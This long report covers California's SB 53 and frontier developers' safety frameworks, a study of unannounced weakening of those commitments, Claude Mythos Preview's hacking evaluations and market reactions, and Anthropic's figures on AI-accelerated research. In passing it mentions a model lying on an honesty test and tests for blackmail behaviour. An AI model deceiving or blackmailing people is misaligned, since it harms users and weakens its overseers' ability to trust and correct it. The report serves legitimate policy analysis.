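There were also problems with timing in 2026. A week before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on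 the unannounced Gemini 3.1 Pro. If she is right, users had a new model for seven days without a model card. SB 53 requires a report for a new or substantially modified model, so whether a developer publishes one depends largely on what it is willing to call new.

Anthropic's response resembles OpenAI's. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them.

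The law hasn't made the companies' reports alike either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card for the preview lacked many things that Anthropic's cards include.

### Vague promises and checkable ones

Gallagher argues that if companies write their own rules, they will end up with the weakest ones. She writes on behalf of the Midas Project, which has an interest in the conclusion, but the pattern of two frameworks supports her. If SB 53 makes a promise enforceable, a careful lawyer will advise the company to put as few promises as possible in the document the law covers. Phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable" are easy to comply with.

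This vagueness predates SB 53, though the law may discourage developers from becoming more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the month before the law took effect, scored every developer it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Developers often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards.

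Precise safety commitments are risky for developers because anyone can see when a model exceeds a stated limit. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on that test, and it had to argue that the limit didn't apply to coding models. No law bound xAI then, but the same release in 2026 could have brought a penalty. OpenAI stated its February promise in words rather than numbers, and people were still arguing months later about what it meant.

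Developers also face pressure to avoid ratings that trigger burdensome commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. OpenAI doesn't seem to have given in to such pressure in its 2026 ratings, since it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" without firm proof and Astra "critical" despite the delays. The February dispute was about what the rating required. A developer can rate a model honestly and still avoid much of the burden by interpreting those requirements narrowly.

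The Midas Project could make its accusations without a leak or an inspection, but only because OpenAI had published something to compare its conduct with. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the law's lack of detailed requirements is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that officials shouldn't write the technical rules, but she wants an expert body independent of the companies to do it, much as one does for accounting. That would address the main weakness in the OpenAI case, where nobody could settle what the company's framework meant before the model shipped.

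As of early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. In October, the California Department of Justice was still investigating OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit that the state filed in November relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Even if the state proved all three violations alleged in September, it could collect at most $3 million under SB 53, or about 0.0004% of OpenAI's value, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion.

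In August, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, though it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the head of an AI company who thinks this requirement could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford the monitoring. It would do so only if it applied to companies below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Developers also couldn't weaken this requirement by rewriting their own frameworks, as they can with most of SB 53.

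## How developers revise their published testing commitments

SB 53 makes a large developer follow its safety framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework. If it no longer wants to run a test it has promised, it can delete the promise and then skip the test without breaking any rule. Under Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's main duties, the one condition is that the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". As DLA Piper (2025) points out, the law doesn't define that term. It also doesn't require the developer to list what it changed.

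*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much readers can learn about such revisions from the developers' own accounts. On a strict count, the accounts did not identify 64% of the important changes. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them or removed them from the framework. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the study can't show whether the law has made revisions clearer.

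### How the study counted changes

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version and whatever the companies had published about each revision. Where a company's site no longer had the original file, Zhu used the Internet Archive. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

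A commitment is a statement that the developer does, will or may do something. A change to a commitment is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firmly it binds the developer, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "we will test" with "we may test" is material, but rewording a promise without changing its strength is not.

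Zhu classified each material change as announced, partly announced or silent, based on what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. Suppose a company used to test for biological weapons risks every three months and now tests every six. The change is announced if the company writes "we now test every six months instead of three". It is partly announced if the company writes "we adjusted our testing schedule", because readers learn that the schedule changed but not how. It is silent if the company writes only "we made various improvements". Zhu uses "silent" to describe the published record and doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

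The silent revision rate has two forms:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

If a revision contains 20 material changes, of which 6 are silent and 7 partly announced, the strict rate is 13 ÷ 20 = 65% and the lenient rate is 6 ÷ 20 = 30%.

### What the accounts left out

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. The other six developers made 392 material changes in eight revisions. They announced 140, partly announced 134 and said nothing about 118, which gives a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%.

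| Revision | New version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments that got weaker or left the framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
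| Microsoft, first to second | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

These rates depend on whether one counts individual promises or whole sections. If a company loosens five promises in one section and announces only one of the changes, counting by promise gives four unannounced changes. When Zhu counted by section instead, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

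One of OpenAI's silent changes affected outside testing. In December 2023, the company promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that others could test its models more deeply. The April 2025 version leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and its 12-item changelog does not include this change.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The revision shortened the wording to "has been used" and replaced the example with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" such definitions, so Zhu counted the change as partly announced. Zhu emphasizes the loss of the number, but the removal of "can" may matter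 more for testing. Read literally, the new threshold applies only after somebody has used the model to accelerate research, so no earlier test could show that the model had crossed it.

Developers can also change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label. The replacement of Meta's framework in March 2025 included two material changes, one of which narrowed the scope of the whole framework from models that match or exceed the most capable ones to only those that exceed them. The 64% doesn't include replacements like this.

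### Whether weaker means worse

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. The count gives every change equal weight, so abandoning a promise to pause development counts the same as reviewing a document less often. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

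Other reviewers found the same trend in the most important promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, so its emphasis isn't surprising, but the panel read the documents for a different purpose than Zhu did, and its finding gives Zhu's result some support.

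Weakening a commitment can lead to more honest testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, used to imply that the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, but version 3.0 dropped this. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. They disliked the revision at first but came to think that admitting real constraints is better than keeping promises the company won't follow. They also worry that rivals will loosen their own commitments without adopting the risk reports that Anthropic introduced with the change.

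Their argument applies only to changes that readers know about. In its long explanation of ending the pause commitment, Anthropic did not mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without giving a reason in the new text.

Developers were less clear about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings more vaguely. They may have wanted to avoid criticism, or the people who wrote the accounts may have been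 keener to explain the new measures they had worked on.

### How far to trust the figures

Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, had the models repeat the coding three times, and re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the earlier codes. No second person coded the changes independently, and Zhu both wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was also one of the developers studied, although the results are not especially favorable to its frameworks.

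The strict rate barely changed during these checks, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced, so the 30% figure is much less reliable than the 64%.

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on the line between "announced" and "partly announced", where the coders disagreed most. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they matched Zhu's three-way labels only about three-quarters of the time. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but four of the eight contained four or fewer strengthenings, so one different judgment could change the result for that revision.

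Zhu had no comparison group either. Nobody has measured how much drug companies or banks leave out when they revise similar documents, so 64% may or may not be unusual.

### Before and after January 2026

Three of the eight revisions with an account came before SB 53 took effect, and five came after. The strict rate rose from 60% before the law took effect to 67% after, while the share of changes that weakened or removed commitments fell from 78% to 72%. Zhu concludes that silence did not decrease after developers became obliged to justify revisions, but makes no claim about cause.

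Even that modest comparison is hard to interpret, because the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The starting date is also unclear, because Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, which is in the earlier group, came after the EU's duties had begun but a week before California's governor signed SB 53.

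The larger problem is that the rate measures something SB 53 doesn't require. A developer could publish a careful justification that identifies none of the changes, comply with the 30-day rule and still score 100%. A more direct test would be whether developers gave any reasons at all. xAI's June 2026 revision stands out on this test because Zhu found no account of it. The revision made 44 material changes, including removing the numerical limit on lying that one of the company's models had appeared to break in August 2025. If SB 53 covers that framework and the revision was a "material modification", xAI should have published a justification by the end of July.

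Microsoft's revision contains the clearest sign of legal influence. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice call for a review at least once a year, so Microsoft seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise with the legal minimum.

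### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic meets SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The largest revision in Zhu's later group, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore changed a document that Anthropic doesn't treat as its framework under the act. Leaving this revision out makes little difference to the result, since the strict rate for the other four is also 67%.

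Developers could abandon their safety commitments quietly under SB 53, as the revisions to Anthropic's compliance framework show. When Anthropic introduced the framework in December 2025, it wrote that the law ensures that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". It revised the framework in March, June and July 2026 and described each revision in a changelog, which is more than SB 53 requires. But Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the framework's host site. In the changelog entry for March, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this whether the tiers became stricter or looser, and they can't check without the old text.

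Outsiders can trace changes to Anthropic's voluntary commitments much more easily than changes to its legally binding ones. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog going back to 2023, and the company has published redlines (marked-up copies showing every insertion and deletion) for five of its revisions. SB 53 allows this difference because it requires a developer to publish a modified framework but not to keep the old one online.

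### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthened or weakened it, in a form that readers can check against the text. Readers need to know what changed in a framework as well as the justification for changing it.

The EU's rules come closer to this than California's. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice requires signatories to include a changelog "describing how and why" they updated a framework, and to give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. A general phrase about adjusted thresholds might satisfy the changelog requirement, but the AI Office can compare the full versions itself. The public may see only a summary.

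Even a long explanation of a revision can leave many changes unclear or unmentioned. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but fully identified only 28 of 86 material changes. Redlines, which mark edits in the text itself, are more complete. When the company moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while its two written summaries clearly identified only three.

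A redline can also make important changes hard to find, because it marks a corrected typo and a deleted safety test in the same way. It doesn't always show whether a change made a commitment stronger or weaker, and a redline of a complete rewrite like version 3.0 would mark nearly the whole document. Readers can also miss a published redline. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on changes to a promise about future safeguards that the company's version history didn't highlight. The article was later updated to clarify that a redline linked from the same page had covered them.

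A compulsory list would avoid some of this, but journalists could quote each weakened promise, so a company might delay a sensible correction or write vaguer promises that it would rarely have to revise. The developer would also decide which changes were material, at least until somebody challenged it. Zhu warns that companies might comply in form alone, by marking every edit without flagging the important ones.

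A simpler rule requiring developers to keep every old version public would bring much of the benefit. In Zhu's study, language models agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but disagreed about whether the developer had properly announced the change. Outsiders could now compile a reasonable list of changes with little effort for any framework whose earlier versions they can still read. For the first three versions of Anthropic's compliance framework, they would have to ask the company for the text.

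## Claude Mythos Preview's hacking test results and their readers

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and turn them into working attacks. The company gave it only to selected organizations and published its test results. Within a week, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its own results. Bank regulators, investors, security specialists and journalists could all read the same figures. Hardly anyone disputed the figures, but readers disagreed about whether the model was much better than earlier ones and whether Anthropic's warnings were mainly marketing. Otherwise, their reactions differed mostly because they had different decisions to make.

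### A leak, an announcement and a system card

Anthropic first disclosed the model by accident, in a draft blog post it had left in a data store that anyone could search. Nolan (2026) reported this on March 26 in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that hackers with such models could outpace defenders. The passages Nolan quoted contained no test scores. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that a few customers were trying the model.

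The April 7 announcement introduced Project Glasswing, which gave Microsoft, Google, Apple and other large organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic published the system card the same day.

No law required the leak or the announcement, but SB 53 probably required part of the system card. Anthropic never released the model to the public, but Glasswing partners used it to secure their own software, so the act's exemption for evaluation access probably didn't apply. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) says partners were already using the model in March. If that use went beyond evaluation, a report may have been due then. The card covers tests under both Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the compliance framework it wrote for SB 53. Most of its more than 200 pages, including a psychiatrist's assessment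 of the model, go well beyond what the law requires.

Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was voluntary too. SB 53 didn't require it, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its own policy hadn't either. Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Security Institute access for its tests, which no law required.

### What the figures measure

Anthropic reported three main hacking tests in the card. The model solved all 35 exercises from a public set in each of ten attempts, so Anthropic no longer considers that set informative. It reproduced known flaws in real software in 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. It was far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. However, Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defenses for the test, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had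 since fixed.

Anthropic also concluded in the card that catastrophic risks "remain low". That conclusion covered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developer's wishes, and the automation of research. It didn't cover customers using the model for hacking, which was the danger that led Anthropic to restrict access, so it doesn't conflict with that decision, though it may seem to.

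The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture-the-flag" exercises, averaged over five runs. In these exercises, a model must find and exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The 73%, which is the institute's best-known figure, is a success rate per attempt, so the model may have solved some exercises on only some of its attempts. The exercises test separate skills, while a real attack combines many of them.

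The institute's second test, which was closer to a real attack, simulated a corporate network that takes 32 steps to control completely. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In its seven failed attempts, it averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

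The institute explained that its simulations were easier than many real targets because nobody was defending the network, common security tools were missing, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system. It got stuck on the system's ordinary computers, so the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

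News coverage left out some of these limits. The institute wrote that no model could complete expert-level exercises before April 2025, a year before it tested Mythos. BeInCrypto's article included that date, but its headline, *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*, left it out, which suggests that Mythos was the first model to solve such tasks.

It later emerged that Anthropic had two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a stronger one that it gave to its partners on April 7. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some outside evaluators had tested the early version. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model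 "appears to have gained new capabilities", but Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one that partners had been using since April. The institute's April figures therefore seem to have understated what the partners' version could do.

### How share prices moved

Cybersecurity shares fell the day after the leak, rose on the day of the announcement and fell again two days later. The March 27 figures are mid-session prices from ShareCompare (2026). The April 7 figures come from Parameter (2026), a small financial news site, and the April 9 figures are closing prices from CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. For comparison, the February column shows the reaction to an ordinary Anthropic product, a tool that scans code for flaws, as reported in B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026).

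| Company | February 23, after the code scanner | March 27, after the leak | April 7, day of the announcement and system card | April 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike | almost −10% | −5.4% | +6.2% | −7.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −3% | −5.5% | +4.9% | −3.9% |
| Zscaler | almost −10% | −5.6% | no figure | −11.4% |

Investors welcomed the announcement at first, possibly because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing partners. On April 9, a fund that tracks software companies fell 3.9% to its lowest close since November 2023 while the broader market rose, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

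The announcement and the system card came out together, so prices can't show which one investors were reacting to. None of these moves could have been a reaction to the 73% figure, because the institute didn't publish it until April 13. In March, investors sold before they had seen any test scores.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, used an event study to try to isolate the effect of the announcement (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, *A Mythos moment?*). They first estimated how cybersecurity shares usually move with the Nasdaq 100 index, using prices from before the leak. They then added up the differences between each share's actual and predicted returns from April 7 onward. The shares did much worse than predicted. This method removes the effect of movements in the whole market, but not the effect of the large amount of other news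 about the same companies.

### Why a price fall doesn't measure danger

Investors seem to have worried mainly about competition. The falls on April 9 also hit Adobe, Workday and Intuit, which sell software for design, human resources and tax returns, according to Reuters, *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026). Investors would have little reason to sell shares in a maker of tax software because a model can break into networks, but they might sell because it can write good code. Reuters quoted a market strategist who thought Mythos showed the weakness of existing software and the progress of AI relative to older software companies.

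There was also news that day unrelated to the model's safety. Reuters mentioned a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran, worries about private lending to technology companies, and a broker's downgrade of Zscaler. According to *Software stocks selloff* (2026), Meta had just unveiled a new model, Anthropic had just unveiled a set of tools for building AI agents, and the short seller Michael Burry had commented on competitive threats. Cybersecurity shares recovered on March 30, and investingLive's *Anthropic's Mythos leak is about more than cybersecurity stocks* credited much of the rise to another event unrelated to the model's safety, the purchase of $10 million of Palo Alto Networks shares by the company's head.

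The February falls support the same conclusion. CrowdStrike's shares fell more after the code scanner than after the leak or on April 9, even though the scanner is a defensive product. Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026) reported that software shares had also fallen earlier that month, after Anthropic launched tools for legal, sales and marketing work. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that, around 29 releases of leading models, companies whose shares tend to rise with AI did better than companies whose shares don't. Investors thus reassess winners and losers when a new model comes out, whether or not its developer warns that it is dangerous.

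Investors can also agree that a model is dangerous but disagree about what a security company is worth. Suppose two investors accept that Mythos is excellent at hacking. One expects companies to use it instead of CrowdStrike's products, so she sells. The other expects more attacks and therefore more demand for protection, so he buys. A third investor, who thinks the story is hype, might also buy once the price has fallen. A rise in the price could therefore mean that investors fear the model or that they don't believe in it.

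All of these views had supporters. Analysts at the investment bank Stephens thought such models might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security, according to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026). ShareCompare reported that analysts at another bank, Berenberg, told clients the functions under discussion weren't new in principle. Aldasoro and colleagues note that many people attributed the falls to fears that existing security products would become obsolete. They add that a more dangerous world might instead have raised demand for those products.

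Anthropic's own shares, the most relevant ones, weren't publicly traded in April, and the company didn't file its prospectus until later in the year. Investors could express a view only by trading shares in its competitors, customers and partners.

### Regulators and security teams

Financial regulators had to decide whether banks were prepared. Capital Brief, citing Bloomberg, wrote that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the risks. Mosk quotes the governor of the Bank of England as saying the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Whether the success rate was 73% or 60% hardly mattered for the regulators' decision, because a bank needs months or years to replace old software, which gives its regulator reason to act on a plausible warning.

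By July, the authorities had responded differently. The European Central Bank told banks to strengthen their defenses. The governor of the Bank of England called that warning "sensible" but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts", and a senior Federal Reserve official also favored a lighter touch, according to a report carried by Euronext. They differed over how to supervise banks, but nothing in the report suggests that they interpreted the test results differently.

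Companies' security teams mostly had to decide what to fix first. The AI Security Institute recommended regular updates, strict access controls and good logging, which were already sensible before Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* led with this advice, while BeInCrypto led with the 73% figure. Both accurately reported part of the same evaluation. The advice was more useful to someone running a network, because the model had overcome only weak defenses in the tests.

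### Whether the warning was marketing

Some readers doubted Anthropic's motives. Capital Brief called the claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release "a lovely piece of marketing copy". In *Mythos or mirage*, an article for a security business owned by Airbus, Jowers (2026) urged readers to look past the marketing to the practical burdens of using such a model. The suspicion is reasonable, because calling a model dangerously good at hacking also means calling it very capable.

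Details of the leak partly support it. The draft was part of a planned product launch, and in it Anthropic boasted about the model's scores in coding and academic reasoning as well as hacking. According to Nolan, Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so keeping it from the public may have cost the company less in lost sales than it appeared. Some investors treated the test results as a sign of quality. The fund manager ARK Invest highlighted the score of 83% for reproducing known flaws in its newsletter and argued that Glasswing would increase demand for security companies' products, according to Benzinga (2026).

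But a company can have a commercial motive for a true warning, so the sceptics also need evidence that the model was less capable than Anthropic claimed. Their best argument was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, seemed just as good and caused no catastrophe. Aldasoro and colleagues report success rates on the institute's expert-level exercises of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos, but don't explain why the Mythos figure differs from the original 73%. The institute has 95 exercises at four levels of difficulty, so if the levels are about equal in size, the gap of 2.8 percentage points between the models is less than one exercise.

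Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and found that the early version of Mythos was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to partners was much better. That version was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several older tests did not show the difference because both models scored near the maximum.

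The combined tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. The sceptics have a stronger case about how well Mythos finds new flaws. Partners and other large organizations reported far more serious flaws after the launch, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. The lead maintainer of curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, saw no evidence that Mythos was better than those tools at finding problems. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been good at it too.

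Mosk provides evidence from actual use. Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology companies that couldn't get the model. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change; the share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws whether a company discloses 1,000 or 2,500, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56%. The study supports Anthropic's claim that defenders could find many more flaws with the model, and gives no sign that publishing them helped attackers. But Anthropic chose the companies, and the study compares Mythos with the weaker AI tools that other companies had. It therefore can't show how much of the increase came from the model and how much from extra effort.

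The warning was therefore largely accurate, and probably also good publicity. Developers that benefit from such publicity may prefer tests that make a model look powerful. A high blackmail rate is not good publicity, so a disclosure law could discourage developers from testing a model's behavior, while they would still willingly publish tests of its abilities.

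## Anthropic's figures on AI-accelerated research in three documents

Investors, regulators and security teams all read the same figures about Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gave different readers different accounts of how much AI was speeding up its own research. In August 2026, the company told the public that the speed-up was still less than twofold. On November 5, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met a safety threshold for such a doubling.

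| Document | What it said about the pace | What required it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk report, public version, August 14 | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two | Anthropic's own voluntary policy |
| Risk report, private version | Probably just under two, plausibly above | No law; Anthropic chose to show it to METR |
| METR's assessment and review, November 5 | About twice the earlier rate; the public report understated the acceleration | Nothing; Anthropic invited METR |
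| Share prospectus, November 2 version | The company might be approaching the threshold | Federal securities law |
| Share prospectus, November 10 version | The company has met the threshold, based on expected progress | Federal securities law |

The pace of AI-accelerated research matters for safety because a developer whose models help build better models could end up with dangerous ones before its safeguards are ready. SB 53 requires confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't require developers to publish a figure for this pace.

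### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. The company had committed to such reports in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the report for revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company didn't have to disclose.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk that AI could automate research and development (R&D) as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic said this help had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled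 its speed.

In the public version, Anthropic said only "not yet by a factor of 2", but it was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

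Anthropic's best guess was the same in both versions, so the public statement wasn't plainly false, but it left out the uncertainty. Someone who sees a 40% chance of a more than twofold speed-up can honestly say that the speed-up is probably lower, but a reader who is told "not yet" will assume that the chance is small. The omission mattered more than usual because a twofold speed-up was also the level at which Anthropic's policy called for extra safeguards.

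METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa writes that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

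None of this shows that Anthropic left out the caveat because it was alarming, which would be selective reporting. Anthropic gave the private version to METR, an outside reviewer, with permission to comment on the difference, and a company trying to hide the caveat would be unlikely to do that. But without METR, the public would probably not have learned of the difference.

METR (2026) had also criticized the section on automated R&D in the previous risk report, from February, finding that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it.

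### How METR estimated a doubling

METR's assessment was a much larger project than its reviews. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

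The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on this scale after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the method of analysis. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

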